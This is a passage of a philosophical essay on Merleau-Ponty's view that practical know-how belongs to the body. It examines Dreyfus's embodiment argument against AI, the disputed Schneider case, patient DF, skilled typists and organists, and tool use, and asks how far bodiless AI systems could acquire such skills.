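# Merleau-Ponty on the Body and Practical Knowledge, and What His Account Means for Artificial Intelligence

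## What Merleau-Ponty claimed about the body and practical knowledge

Whether a system without a body can understand a practice such as riding, cooking or nursing depends on what kind of knowledge the practice involves. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961) held that knowing how to do something belongs to a moving, perceiving body before it belongs to thought. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, later applied this view to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that a machine without a body like ours could not learn our skills.

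Merleau-Ponty worked in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, before they theorize about its causes. He was the leading academic proponent of existentialism and phenomenology in post-war France, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty*, and he drew freely on the psychology and neurology of his day. His account of skill is mainly in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945).

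Practical knowledge, or know-how, is the ability to do something well and to adjust to circumstances. It differs, at least on the face of it, from knowing that something is true: a person can know that horses shy at flapping plastic and still not know how to stay on when one does. (Some philosophers argue that know-how is knowledge of truths after all.)

### Empiricism and intellectualism

Merleau-Ponty rejected both empiricism and intellectualism. Applied to skill, empiricism treats a skill as a collection of reflexes that repetition has linked to stimuli, while intellectualism treats skilled action as thought directing a mechanical body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces both views to the assumption that the world consists of ready-made objects, which perception only has to register or reconstruct. On either view, the body is another of these objects, and something else has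 to make it move.

Merleau-Ponty points out, against empiricism, that learners acquire a way of dealing with a type of situation rather than a set of links between single movements and single stimuli. They can carry it out with different parts of the body. A cook with both hands full shuts a drawer with her hip, though nobody drilled her in that movement. The different occasions share a meaning for the person acting, which a list of stimulus–response pairs leaves out.

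Merleau-Ponty begins his case against intellectualism with the example of learning a dance. He denies that the learner just analyses the steps into a formula and then rebuilds them from movements she already knows, such as walking and running, because the formula does not become a dance until the body has taken it up. He supports this with cases of neurological patients. The best known is Schneider, a brain-injured soldier who kept his everyday habits. Other patients could copy a doctor's gestures when they stood beside him and watched him in a mirror, but not when they faced him. They could state and picture the movement correctly (right hand to right ear, left hand to nose), but would then touch one ear with each hand.

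These failures show that explicitly thinking of a movement is not enough to produce it, but skilled movement might still depend on representations, meaning inner states that stand for a goal or a limb's position. An intellectualist can reply that the injury destroyed an unconscious representation that the skill requires. Merleau-Ponty considers a version of this reply, in which the patients have lost a general capacity for symbols. He rejects it because they can still describe the gesture, and concludes that they have lost a motor function. He may well be right, but a motor function could itself use representations, and much of the later argument about machines depends on this point.

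### The vocabulary of bodily skill

Merleau-Ponty took the term "body schema" from psychology to describe what lies between reflex and thought. Psychologists had first used it for a stock of associated images of the body, and later for an awareness of the body as a whole. He thought both versions missed the schema's connection with tasks. He used the term for the mostly unnoticed grasp of one's posture and possible movements that guides action. When he leans on a desk with both hands, the hands stand out and the rest of his body "trails behind them like a comet's tail". A man holding a pipe knows where the pipe is, and from that he knows where his hand is, without working it out from the angles of his wrist, elbow and shoulder.

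Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the way a thought or perception is about something. Motor intentionality is the way a movement is directed toward its object, and Merleau-Ponty holds that it does not depend on a prior thought of the goal. If I beckon to a friend across the street, my gesture is directed at him. When he hangs back, I beckon impatiently, without first perceiving his reluctance, then making a decision, then sending an order to my arm.

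By "habit" Merleau-Ponty means an acquired bodily skill that adapts to new situations, not the fixed routine that the English word can suggest. A woman used to wearing a hat with a long feather keeps the feather clear of door frames without calculating, even in doorways she has never been through before.

The intentional arc is harder to define. Merleau-Ponty introduces it as something that projects around us our past, our future, our human surroundings and even our moral situation, and so unites the senses, intelligence and movement. In *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* (1996), Dreyfus gives the term a narrower, more workable sense, in which past skill shapes how a situation now appears and what one feels drawn to do. An experienced cook in the next room can hear that the onions are about to burn, while a beginner hears only frying. This narrower sense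 is the one that people can look for in a machine. Dreyfus thought that artificial neural networks offered a model of it, because training changes their connections, and so their response to the next input, without storing particular episodes. Merleau-Ponty's broader sense requires much more, including having a future and a moral situation.

The sounds the cook hears also move her to act. A solicitation is an invitation to act that someone with the relevant skill feels in a situation. Dreyfus gives the example of a tennis player on form, who feels her arm go up and feels the court, the ball and her running opponent draw it into position.

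Maximal grip is the body's tendency to move toward the best position for perceiving or handling something. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large canvas and closer to a small one until the picture is clear, usually without noticing. Dreyfus (2002), in *Intelligence without representation*, extends the idea to skilled action in general. The skilled person senses that the situation departs from some optimum, feels this as a tension, and moves to reduce it, without needing to have the end state in mind. Dreyfus borrows Merleau-Ponty's analogy of a soap film, which becomes a sphere because each bit of it responds to local forces, without any plan of a sphere.

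The analogy shows that an orderly result can come about without a representation of it, but not that human skill works this way. Dreyfus's most striking evidence that it does comes from flight instructors who taught beginners a rule for the order in which to scan the instruments, and believed that they followed it themselves. Air Force psychologists recorded the instructors' eye movements in simulated flight and found that they did not follow it. Their gaze varied with the situation and fitted no rule that anyone could see. So experts can be wrong about how they exercise a skill, and may not be guided by the rules they teach. But the recordings cannot exclude a more complicated rule that operates in the brain and is inaccessible to introspection.

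### "I can", and what counts as a body

Merleau-Ponty sums up his position by saying that consciousness is originally an "I can" and not an "I think that". The phrase "I can" comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. Merleau-Ponty argues that thought about space rests on practical familiarity with it. Before anyone judges that a stair is eighteen centimetres high, they already encounter it as something to climb. He applies this to language too, saying that the word "on" would mean the same as "under" or "next to" for a subject whose body did not place it in front of a world with an up and a down.

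This is a plausible account of where such words first get their meaning. It leaves open whether a later learner without a body could pick up that meaning from speakers who have one.

The formula also leaves open how much of a body the "I can" requires. Dreyfus finds three senses of embodiment in the book and uses the example of a chair to distinguish them. The first is innate bodily structure. Human beings tire, and their knees bend in a way that lets them sit on a chair, unlike a flamingo's. The second is general skill, which all normal human beings acquire. A chair draws someone to sit only after they have learned to sit. The third is cultural skill, such as posting a letter in a mailbox. Sitting on chairs is in that respect cultural too, since a chair draws only people who grew up where chairs are used for sitting, which they were not in traditional Japan.

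Dreyfus then concedes that the body's actual shape plays little role in *Phenomenology of Perception*, where Merleau-Ponty uses it mainly to show, against Jean-Paul Sartre, that it is not up to us which mountains we can cross. Merleau-Ponty is interested instead in the capacity to act. A being with no body could therefore master chess by playing on an imagined board, provided it could perceive or imagine positions and act to change them. Dreyfus calls this an attenuated sense of embodiment, and many computer programs would seem to be embodied in this sense.

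Yet the same essay ends with a much more demanding claim, that networks would not acquire our skills until someone put them into robots with a body structure like ours. To learn human skills, a network has to treat as similar the situations that human beings treat as similar. But any two things resemble each other in indefinitely many ways, and a set of examples does not determine which resemblances matter. Dreyfus argues that for human beings the body narrows the choice. The brain's architecture limits the possible responses from the start. The body's build then determines what a child meets early and often, since things within reach come first and things too large or too far away come later or not at all. Body structure also determines what counts as success, because a creature learns from whatever brings it closer to maximal grip. A network with no front or back and no preferred way of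 moving lacks these constraints, and Dreyfus thought the odds against its generalising as we do were "overwhelming".

The argument is strong against a network that has to learn on its own. Its weak point is the assumption that only a body could supply the missing constraints. People have already sorted the world by the similarities that matter to them, and they have left an enormous record of the results in what they write, draw and film. A network that learns from this record might learn to sort things the same way without the body that first produced the sorting.

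### Three strengths of claim

"Skill needs a body" can mean several things, and evidence about one may not bear on the others. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020), a review of experiments on movement and perceptual learning, distinguishes three roles a factor can play. A facilitating factor ("contextual" in the paper's terms) changes how something comes about but not whether it does. An enabling factor is causally necessary. A constitutive factor is part of what makes the thing what it is.

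Long arms help with swimming. Water plays an enabling role in knowing how to swim if, as seems likely, nobody learns without getting into it. But the water is not part of what a swimmer knows when she sits on the beach afterwards. If Merleau-Ponty is right, her body's readiness to float, kick and breathe in time is part of what she knows.

Different evidence would refute each claim about the body. The facilitating claim fails if learners with bodies do no better than learners without them. The enabling claim fails if even one learner without a body acquires the skill. The constitutive claim is harder to refute, because its defender can always say that the bodiless learner has acquired something else. To keep the claim from becoming true by definition, we have to judge the learner as people judge each other, by whether it does the task well and adjusts when circumstances change. If it does,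 the defender has to explain what is missing besides a body. People who lose the use of their bodies after learning a skill also help test whether the body is part of the skill or only a cause of it, since only a part has to remain for as long as the skill does.

By this measure, Dreyfus's argument about networks is an enabling claim, specifically about bodies of the human type. Merleau-Ponty makes a constitutive claim when he writes that it is the body that "understands" a new movement. One of these claims could be true even if the other is false.

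### Four kinds of system without a body

The phrase "AI without a body" covers at least four arrangements. The simplest is a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) trained only on text. It can learn about riding only from what people have written about it, though that may be more than it sounds. *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (2026) discusses Alexander Bie and Mark Grimshaw-Aagaard's idea of an "inherited phenomenology", in which models acquire concepts shaped by human bodies because they learn from data that humans produced. The same paper cautions that this requires a complex translation between human embodiment and the machine's.

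A model that also learns from images and video has some access to how riding looks, but it sees from viewpoints that other people chose, whereas Merleau-Ponty's gallery visitor moves to find her own. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) argues that such models only label and classify what they see, while seeing a cup makes a person think of drinking. The paper calls robotics "external" embodiment and holds that models need an internal kind as well.

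An agent acting in software is another case. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else. It has no limbs, but its actions change the situation it faces next, which is all Dreyfus required of his bodiless chess player. Lastly, a model can control a robot it was not trained on. It has cameras and motors, and perhaps hands, but it has never practiced with them. Since Dreyfus's argument concerns learning, this model's success would count against it in a way that the success of a robot with long practice in its own body would not.

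The same model can appear in all four arrangements, so the important differences are in what the system learned from and what it can act on. Every model runs on physical hardware, but that does not make its know-how embodied. Dreyfus remarks that calling know-how embodied on those grounds trivialises the idea, because a computer needs its chips whether or not anything solicits it to act. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defends a position between Dreyfus's and the view that text is enough. It argues that intelligence requires grounding, roughly a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for, but does not require embodiment.

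Competent performance, understanding and conscious experience are also separate things that such systems might have or lack. A nurse performs competently when she changes a dressing correctly. She understands what she is doing if she can also see that this patient has gone grey, stop, and do something else. Her conscious experience is what it is like for her to be in that room. Critics often charge that AI research confuses performance with understanding. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest's view that current systems are "decoys", which tempt researchers to mistake success at particular tasks for human-like cognition. The warning is fair, but it is useful only if there are separate tests for understanding. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) suggests where to look for them by describing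 understanding as a stable but revisable practical grip that holds up and repairs itself across contexts.

The cases from Schneider to present-day robots concern performance and understanding in these senses, not conscious experience. This leaves out part of what Merleau-Ponty meant, because he drew his terms from experience, and a solicitation is by definition something felt. In a machine, we can check whether the right situation reliably prompts the right action, and whether the action changes when the situation does.

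## Schneider, a brain-injured soldier whose habits survived

Johann Schneider was a 24-year-old miner serving in the German army when splinters from a mine struck the back of his head on 4 June 1915. He was unconscious for four days. The following February he entered a Frankfurt hospital for brain injuries, where the psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein studied him. They and their colleagues published more than four hundred pages about him between 1918 and 1932, and Merleau-Ponty took the case from these reports.

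Gelb and Goldstein thought at first that Schneider's trouble was purely visual. His eyes worked, but he saw only coloured patches and could not make out shapes, a failure neurologists call visual agnosia. He recognised a triangle or a letter by tracing its outline with small movements of his head or hand, and did not realise he was doing anything unusual. When the examiners held his head still, or flashed a word too briefly for him to trace it, he could not read.

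In *Motor Intentionality and the Case of Schneider*, Jensen (2009) retells the main observations from later reports on his movements. In daily life Schneider took a handkerchief from his pocket and blew his nose much as anyone does, and he could usually do such things with his eyes closed. But when the examiners blindfolded him and told him to point to his nose, he could not do it in the ordinary, immediate way.

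To draw a circle in the air, Schneider first set his whole body moving, then gradually confined the movement to his arm. He waved the arm in straight and curved lines, apparently at random, until he felt that one of them was the beginning of a circle. Then he promptly finished the circle.

Goldstein called habitual everyday movements "concrete" and isolated, arbitrary movements on request "abstract". The muscles may do the same thing in both. A request does not always make a movement abstract, since Schneider could light a lamp with a match when told to. The distinction seems to depend on whether the movement had a point in the situation as he understood it. Frisch (2015), in *Die Suche der Neuropsychologie nach sich selbst*, a German history of the case, reports that Schneider was at a loss when an examiner asked for a "military salute", but the word *Ehrenbezeugung* (a mark of respect),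 which he connected with something in his own life, made him salute at once.

He also made leather wallets, and Jackson (2017), in *Maurice Merleau‐Ponty's concept of motor intentionality*, puts his output at about three-quarters of a normal worker's. Since he had been a miner before the war, he seems to have learned this trade after the injury, so more survived than his old routines. In Merleau-Ponty's description, the bench, the scissors and the leather drew the necessary movements from him. Razavi (2023), in *From substitute to supplement*, doubts that a trade belongs in the same class as blowing one's nose, and thinks that complex work mixes the two kinds of movement. That seems right, because someone who makes wallets has to notice a crooked seam and decide whether to unpick it.

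### Why neither reflexes nor thought could explain the pattern

If intellectualism is right, a person who cannot perform an action must have a problem with either the thought of the goal or the bodily mechanism that the thought triggers. A pianist who stops in the middle of a piece, for example, must have either forgotten the notes or got a cramp.

Schneider's circle fits neither description. He understood the instruction, because he could tell which of his movements were wrong and when he had hit on the right one. His arm was in working order too, because it made similar movements without difficulty when he was at work. So he had the thought and the mechanism, and still could not simply draw the circle. Merleau-Ponty concludes that the two together are not sufficient for normal action. (Language models that plan a robot's task well and then move its arm badly present a similar puzzle.)

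Schneider's use of a handkerchief raises the opposite question, whether the thought is even necessary. To blow his nose, he had to bring his hand to it. If he did this by knowing where his nose was, in the sense of representing its position, he should have been able to use the same knowledge to point to it. Jensen sets this out as a dilemma for the intellectualist, though Merleau-Ponty does not put it so formally. Either Schneider had this knowledge and it was not enough for pointing, or he lacked it and did not need it to blow his nose.

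Intellectualists could defend their view by treating the successful movements as reflexes. Goldstein at one point compared Schneider's brushing away a mosquito to what people do in their sleep. But a reflex needs a stimulus, and Schneider could carry out habitual actions on request, with no mosquito biting him. Intellectualists could also attribute the difference to purely physical damage that affects pointing and spares grasping. Merleau-Ponty replies that the same nerves and muscles serve both.

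Merleau-Ponty infers that motor intentionality lies between mechanical movement and the thought of a movement: the body itself anticipates the result. When Schneider reaches for the handkerchief, his movement is directed from the start at bringing it to his nose.

Merleau-Ponty reaches his conclusion by eliminating alternatives, but he considers only a few and may have missed the right one. Jensen mentions a proposal by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez that people represent the positions of their body parts in two ways, one for grasping and one for pointing, and that the more basic way does not involve concepts. Schneider could then have kept one and lost the other. This explanation avoids the intellectualism that Merleau-Ponty attacked, because a representation of this kind is not a thought, but it contradicts his claim that motor intentionality works without representations. The handkerchief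 and circle examples do not settle which account is right.

### Whether Schneider kept motor intentionality or lost it

The two halves of the argument are also hard to reconcile, because motor intentionality is what allows Schneider to succeed with the handkerchief but also what he lacks when he fails with the circle. The philosopher Richard Zaner noticed this inconsistency in 1964, and Jensen's paper centres on it. If Merleau-Ponty means the same thing by the term both times, he contradicts himself. If he means only that motor intentionality is present when Schneider succeeds and absent when Schneider fails, then Merleau-Ponty has redescribed the facts without explaining them.

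Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, calls Schneider's experience "a kind of pure motor intentionality", which healthy people also have when they reach for a doorknob without thinking. Kelly argues that grasping involves a different understanding of place from pointing. For example, a burglary victim can point to where her stolen table used to be, but she cannot grasp a mug that is not there.

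As evidence of what Schneider's experience was like, Kelly quotes a passage in which the speaker feels his movements follow from the situation and is scarcely aware of any voluntary initiative. Merleau-Ponty presents these as Schneider's own words. Jensen checked Goldstein's 1923 paper and found that Goldstein wrote them, using the first person to describe how a healthy person experiences everyday routine. Goldstein adds that the patient's experience may hardly differ, so Kelly's reading still has some support, but from a neurologist's conjecture rather than the patient's testimony.

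The mistake also affects the opposite reading. Jackson argues that even Schneider's concrete movements were abnormal, partly because he supposedly felt that they happened without him. This part of her argument fails if the words describe healthy people. Her other evidence includes Merleau-Ponty's remark that Schneider lost all his dexterity when someone interrupted him and reminded him that he was in an experiment.

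In his later writing, Dreyfus holds that Schneider had a reduced form of motor intentionality. Schneider must have had some, because he could switch from cutting to sewing while he made a wallet. But unlike a healthy person at work, he could not remain open to things outside the task, such as a knock at the door, or turn to them without first deciding to.

Jensen's revision follows Dreyfus in treating motor intentionality as a matter of degree. Things that belonged to Schneider's current task prompted him to move, but he no longer noticed other possible actions. He would walk past Goldstein's house without recognising it unless he had set out to visit Goldstein. Merleau-Ponty contrasts this with being at home, where one knows without thinking that the way to the bathroom leads past the bedroom. On this reading, Schneider's use of his handkerchief exaggerates one aspect of normal action. The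 reading is also consistent with Merleau-Ponty's warning that one cannot work out what is normal by reversing a patient's symptoms.

The repair removes the contradiction but weakens Merleau-Ponty's argument. If Schneider's way of reaching for a handkerchief was a product of the injury, then his managing without representing the place of his nose does not show that healthy people manage without it. Jensen's challenge is that movement and conceptual thought may work together from the start in healthy people, and that the injury may have broken up their cooperation. Goldstein came close to this view when he concluded that even normal grasping requires the abstract attitude. If he was right, know-how does not belong to the body *before* it belongs to thought, at least in adults.

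### The doubts about Gelb and Goldstein's reports

All of this assumes that Gelb and Goldstein described their patient correctly. Two re-examinations in the 1940s suggested that they had not. In 1942 the neurologist Bay and his colleagues found Schneider's behaviour in tests artificial and rehearsed, and at odds with how well he recognised things in daily life. When they showed him the same image repeatedly for the same length of time but let him believe the exposures were getting longer, he reported seeing it better and better. They also cited a 1916 essay in which he described a walk through Frankfurt's palm garden in visual detail.

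Two years later another neurologist, Jung, saw Schneider recognise many of the original test pictures straight away. Schneider's head movements had no evident connection with what was in front of him, and they stopped when Jung showed him unfamiliar material that interested him. Georg Goldenberg drew on both examinations and concluded in 2003 that the case was produced jointly by two scientists strongly committed to a holistic theory and a patient eager to please.

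Marotta and Behrmann (2004), in *Patient Schn*, concede that Gelb and Goldstein's evidence was not conclusive, but they are convinced that Schneider had substantial brain damage. A lumbar puncture in 1917 showed raised pressure, and a later recording of his brain activity was slightly abnormal. Other patients with similar agnosia have taken up tracing of their own accord, so Schneider probably did not do it purely for show. Marotta and Behrmann suggest a newer diagnosis, integrative agnosia, in which patients see the parts of a shape but cannot combine them into a whole.

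Another defence, which Jensen takes from the neuropsychologist Martha Farah, is that Schneider had recovered by the time Bay and Jung saw him. He did run a grocery shop from 1932 until bombs destroyed it in 1944, and his village later elected him mayor. But Goldstein examined him again in 1954 and wrote, without giving details, that Schneider's behaviour was completely unchanged. Either recovery cannot explain what Bay and Jung saw, or Goldstein's judgement of this patient is less reliable than Merleau-Ponty needed it to be. Frisch explains the rehearsed manner differently, pointing out that by 1944 Schneider had lost his livelihood in the bombing and had reason to fear for his disability pension.

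The critics' detailed evidence is about Schneider's sight, while Merleau-Ponty's argument depends mainly on his movements. This difference protects the argument only partly, because the same group of researchers made both sets of observations. They tested one man for years without comparing him directly with healthy people, and by their own account they had to train him to describe what he saw. If Schneider had learned what his doctors were looking for, he could also have learned to have trouble making a circle.

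### Patient DF and the slot

Better-controlled evidence comes from a woman known as DF, who lost the ability to see shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale showed her an upright disc with a slot cut in it, which they set at random to 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees for each trial. When they asked DF for the slot's angle, her answers had little relation to the correct one, whether she spoke them or turned a second slot to match. But she was accurate when they had her put her hand or a card through the slot from arm's length. Video recordings showed that her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it left the starting position.

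*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes how Goodale and colleagues later repeated the result with a plaque. DF could not turn the plaque to match the slot while she kept her arm still, but she posted it through the slot accurately. Milner and Goodale explain her case by distinguishing two pathways in the brain: a lower one, the ventral stream, which helps us recognise objects, and an upper one, the dorsal stream, which guides action. DF's injury mainly affected the lower pathway.

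The experiment supports the claim that a person can act on a feature of the world that she cannot report. It does not show that she acts without representing the feature, since the dorsal stream might well represent the slot's angle in a form that only the hand can use. Kelly replies that DF has no way of representing the angle apart from the act of posting. He reports that she learned to get round the tests by starting to post the card, stopping, and announcing that the slot was at the angle of her hand. Kelly suspects that her belief at that moment is about her hand, and that she would go on giving the old answer if someone secretly turned the slot. She probably would, but the same would happen if her brain had represented the slot's angle, set the hand by it, and then stopped updating the representation.

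DF's success also has limits. According to *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds*, she grasps objects proficiently but is poor at picking the part that suits their use, such as the handle of a hammer. Schneider's scissors, by contrast, prompted him to cut. The object's geometry seems to guide DF's hand, with little influence from its purpose. Merleau-Ponty meant a good deal more than this by motor intentionality.

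Results from a related task challenge the interpretation of DF. She cannot judge the size of objects by sight, yet she opens her hand to the right width when she reaches for them. Schenk (2012), in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF when haptic feedback is withdrawn*, found that this advantage disappeared when she could not touch the object at the end of the reach. He proposes that repeatedly touching the object lets her calibrate the visual cues she still has. If so, she has no separate visual sense of size reserved for action.

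Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, defend the original account and argue that DF depends on feedback no more than healthy people do. Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, report that removing touch makes a natural grasp resemble a pantomimed one. On that interpretation, Schenk had turned a concrete movement into something close to an abstract one, which a follower of Merleau-Ponty would expect DF to do worse at. The reply is reasonable, but it would be more persuasive if someone had made the prediction before Schenk's result. That result concerns grip width rather than posting cards, but touch also provides feedback when a card catches on the edge of a slot.

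An earlier experiment by the same researcher may matter more for the philosophy. Schenk (2006), in *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F*, found that DF did well when she had to relate things to her hand and badly when she had to relate objects to one another, in perceptual tasks as well as in movements. The division would then be between locating things relative to the body and locating them relative to one another. Merleau-Ponty would welcome the special place this gives to the body. Bermúdez could welcome it just as much, because a brain can still represent a location relative to the hand.

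### Number and geometry

Merleau-Ponty also drew a broader conclusion from Schneider's case, that abstract thought grows out of the capacity to move. Schneider could do sums, but only by counting on his fingers or running through the number series. He knew that 7 is greater than 4 because it comes later when one counts. He did not understand that he could skip the calculation in 5 + 4 − 4. He could halve a number and double the result to get the original number, but he did not see why this must always happen. He understood that a lamp gives light and a stove gives heat, but not the analogy between them.

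In *Embodied higher cognition*, Halák (2021) develops the connection Merleau-Ponty saw between these failures and the circle in the air. Four copies of a right-angled triangle with two equal sides, turned so that their right angles meet at one point, form a square with four times the triangle's area. Schneider knew what triangles and squares were, but he could not see this, because seeing it requires turning the pieces and putting them together differently.

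The same thing happens with numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 can be added by pairing 1 with 10, 2 with 9 and so on, which gives five pairs of 11, or 55. For any even number *n*, the sum is (*n* ÷ 2) × (*n* + 1). Someone who understands the formula sees the series regrouped into pairs, rather than just adding one number after another. Halák argues that for Merleau-Ponty this regrouping continues, at a higher level, what a moving body does when it picks out new possibilities in its surroundings. Schneider could use structures he had already learned, such as the order of the numbers, but he could not reorganise them. Merleau-Ponty does not mean that people calculate by moving their limbs, and he denies that mathematical understanding reduces to bodily movement or the reverse. Even so, Halák takes the body's role to be constitutive of mathematical understanding.

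In lecture notes from 1953, Merleau-Ponty took Gerstmann's syndrome as a sign that calculation relies on the hand. In this syndrome, damage to the left parietal lobe, toward the back of the brain, can leave adults unable to tell their fingers apart, calculate, write, or distinguish left from right. Halák reports that researchers still have no tested mechanism linking the four symptoms, which may occur together only because the brain areas responsible are next to each other. He also cites research in which healthy people who get better at distinguishing their fingers also get better at finger counting and at judging numerical order. That suggests the hand only facilitates calculation.

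Schneider's failures also have a rival explanation. The psychologist Wilhelm Benary, who tested his arithmetic, thought Schneider had lost a general ability to survey several things at once. That loss could impair arithmetic and geometry even without a motor disorder. And even if Halák describes mathematical insight correctly, one can regroup a series on paper, and it is not obvious why only a creature that moves could do so. Language models have no bodies, so their mathematical work tests the claim more directly than Schneider's case can.

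### If the case report is unreliable

Even if Goldenberg is right and the reports on Schneider are worthless as science, DF still shows that someone can act accurately on what she cannot report. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* contrasts her with patients who have optic ataxia, a disorder usually due to damage in the dorsal stream. These patients describe what they see fluently but have severe difficulty acting on it. Together, DF and these patients provide modern parallels to the examples of the handkerchief and the circle.

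Patients with optic ataxia are not an exact replacement for Schneider. He was valuable to Merleau-Ponty because he could make a movement for one purpose and not for another, which seemed to rule out simple damage to the systems that control movement. An intellectualist can say that optic ataxia is damage of that kind. The patients who could copy a doctor's gesture when they stood beside him, but not when they faced him, are more like Schneider, since their arms could plainly make the movement.

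Losing Schneider as evidence weakens Merleau-Ponty's claim about number and geometry most. That claim needs one patient in whom movement, arithmetic and language all fail in the same way, and neither DF nor any of the patients with optic ataxia is such a case. Merleau-Ponty can still make the narrower claim that being able to say how things are arranged is a different ability from being able to deal with them. To show that a learner needs a body, he would need another kind of evidence, because Schneider and DF had both used their bodies for decades before anyone tested them.

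## The typist, the organist and the blind person's cane

Most of Merleau-Ponty's examples of habit are healthy people who have learned a skill, unlike Schneider, whose injury makes his movements hard to interpret. One is a typist who types well but cannot say where the letters are. Merleau-Ponty calls her skill "knowledge in the hands", which appears only in the effort of typing. She knows where the letters are as she knows where her own knee is, without working it out. He distinguishes this from knowing the place of each key, and he also denies that it is a set of reflexes, each set off by the sight of a letter.

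In this passage, Merleau-Ponty observes that typists cannot say where the keys are, and theorizes that they do not represent the keys' positions at all. Psychologists have since tested the observation.

### What typists can say about the keyboard

Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013), in *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, found that skilled typists' explicit knowledge of the keys is incomplete and inaccurate. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), a hundred students and local residents took a short typing test and then had 80 seconds to write the letters on a blank keyboard. On average they typed 72 words a minute, about six keystrokes a second, with 94 per cent accuracy, but put only 15 letters in the right place.

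Someone who placed the letters at random would get about one right, so 15 out of 26 shows that these typists could write down a good deal about the keyboard, though much less than you would expect from how reliably their fingers find the keys.

Perhaps the typists had once known the whole keyboard and forgotten it. On the usual theory of automatic skills, learners begin with conscious knowledge of each step, which fades once they no longer need it. To test this, the researchers had 24 QWERTY typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. Once they could type on it reasonably well, they placed 17 letters correctly, about as many as typists manage on QWERTY. If conscious knowledge came first and then faded, such recent learners should have done much better. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, concluded that typists never consciously learn the key positions. That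 is a little too strong, since these typists got 17 right, and whether it holds may depend on how people learn. Logan remembered typing classes in which pupils began by memorising the keyboard.

*Do you know where your fingers have been* (Liu, Crump and Logan, 2010) reports an earlier experiment in which typists judged the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or those who typed the two letters first. This fits Merleau-Ponty's description well, since the knowledge became available when the fingers moved. But the typists could then report it, much as DF could announce the angle of the slot after she had started to post the card.

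Looking at the keys does not seem to help people describe them either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ready, Set, Type! Touch Typists Are Faster, But Not By Much* describes a study comparing people who type in the standard way with people who use their own methods. The standard typists were faster, at 80 words a minute against 66. The others looked at the keys more and typed worse as the researchers hid more of the keyboard, yet they remembered the positions no better. They evidently relied partly on seeing the keyboard, so they had not fully absorbed it into what Merleau-Ponty calls bodily space.

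The observation has held up, at least roughly. Merleau-Ponty also seems to be right that typing is more than one reflex per letter, because typists slow down when the letters are jumbled and don't form words. But asking people to fill in a blank keyboard cannot show whether typists' fingers work without any representation of the keys.

### An unfamiliar organ

Organs differ in their number of keyboards and in the arrangement of their stops, the controls that bring different sets of pipes into play. According to Merleau-Ponty, an experienced organist needs only an hour on an unfamiliar instrument before he can perform his programme.

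If his skill were a stored sequence of movements, his left hand would always go to the same spot after a certain chord and pull. On the new organ, it would find the wrong stop there, or no stop. He would have to learn a new sequence for every piece in the concert, and an hour is far too short for that. Merleau-Ponty allows that the old links between chords and movements might form a system and all change together. But then the organist's response to each stop would depend on his grasp of the whole instrument, and the explanation would no longer be mechanical.

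The organist sits down at the new organ, works the pedals, pulls out a few stops and "settles into the organ as one settles into a house". Merleau-Ponty argues that someone drawing up a plan to memorise and consult while playing would not behave this way. When the organist plays, a stop's position matters to him only as the place where he can get a certain sound. One could add that a memorised plan would not be enough anyway, because he would still have to turn "third stop from the left" into a reach of the right length, in time with the music, while his other hand and both feet were busy.

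On this account, the organist brings from one organ to another a general ability to get the sounds he wants from whatever is within reach. Engineers face a related problem when they try to transfer a skill from one robot body to another. In *The Phenomenology of the Pipe Organ*, Kearney (2020) confirms Merleau-Ponty's description from his own experience as an organist. He points out that an organ gets its resonance from the building, so every instrument also has its own acoustics for the player to explore.

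Merleau-Ponty's argument against a stored sequence is good, but his argument against a plan is weaker because it relies on how the organist looks while he rehearses. People who settle into a house do not draw up a plan of it either, but most could sketch one after a few days. Kearney credits the blind organists of nineteenth- and twentieth-century France, such as Jean Langlais, with extraordinary memory as well as touch and hearing. They used these to learn the relative positions of the keyboards, the location of the stops and the distance of the pedals from the bench. That is hard to reconcile with Merleau-Ponty's claim that the organist does not rely on memory of the stops' positions.

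Merleau-Ponty took the organist example from a book on habit and gave no measurements. Researchers could give organists a blank drawing of the console after their hour of practice and ask them to fill it in. If they played well but filled it in badly, as the typists did, it would be much less likely that they were relying on a consciously memorised plan.

### The cane and the rake

Someone using a white cane for the first time notices it pressing against his palm, but with practice he notices the kerb instead. Merleau-Ponty says the cane has then changed from an object the blind man perceives into an instrument "with which he perceives". He now feels things at its tip. He can tell what is within reach without adding the length of the cane to the length of his arm, just as a practised driver sees that her car will fit through a gap without comparing the two widths.

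An intellectualist would say that the blind man still interprets the pressure on his palm as a sign of where the cane is, and the position of the cane as a sign of the kerb, only faster than before. Merleau-Ponty replies that habit relieves the man of the need to interpret. This is convincing as a description of what the man notices, but less so as an account of what his brain does, since a process he no longer notices may still be going on.

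Neuroscientists have looked for signs that the brain treats a tool as part of the body. In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki and colleagues (1996) describe training macaques to fetch distant objects with a rake and recording neurons in a region where touch and vision converge. These neurons responded both to touch on the hand and to things the monkey saw near the hand. While the monkeys were using the rake, the area in which a neuron responded to visible things grew to include either the whole length of the rake or all the space the monkeys could now reach. Iriki (2001) wrote that the neurons seemed to represent an image of the hand that included the tool.

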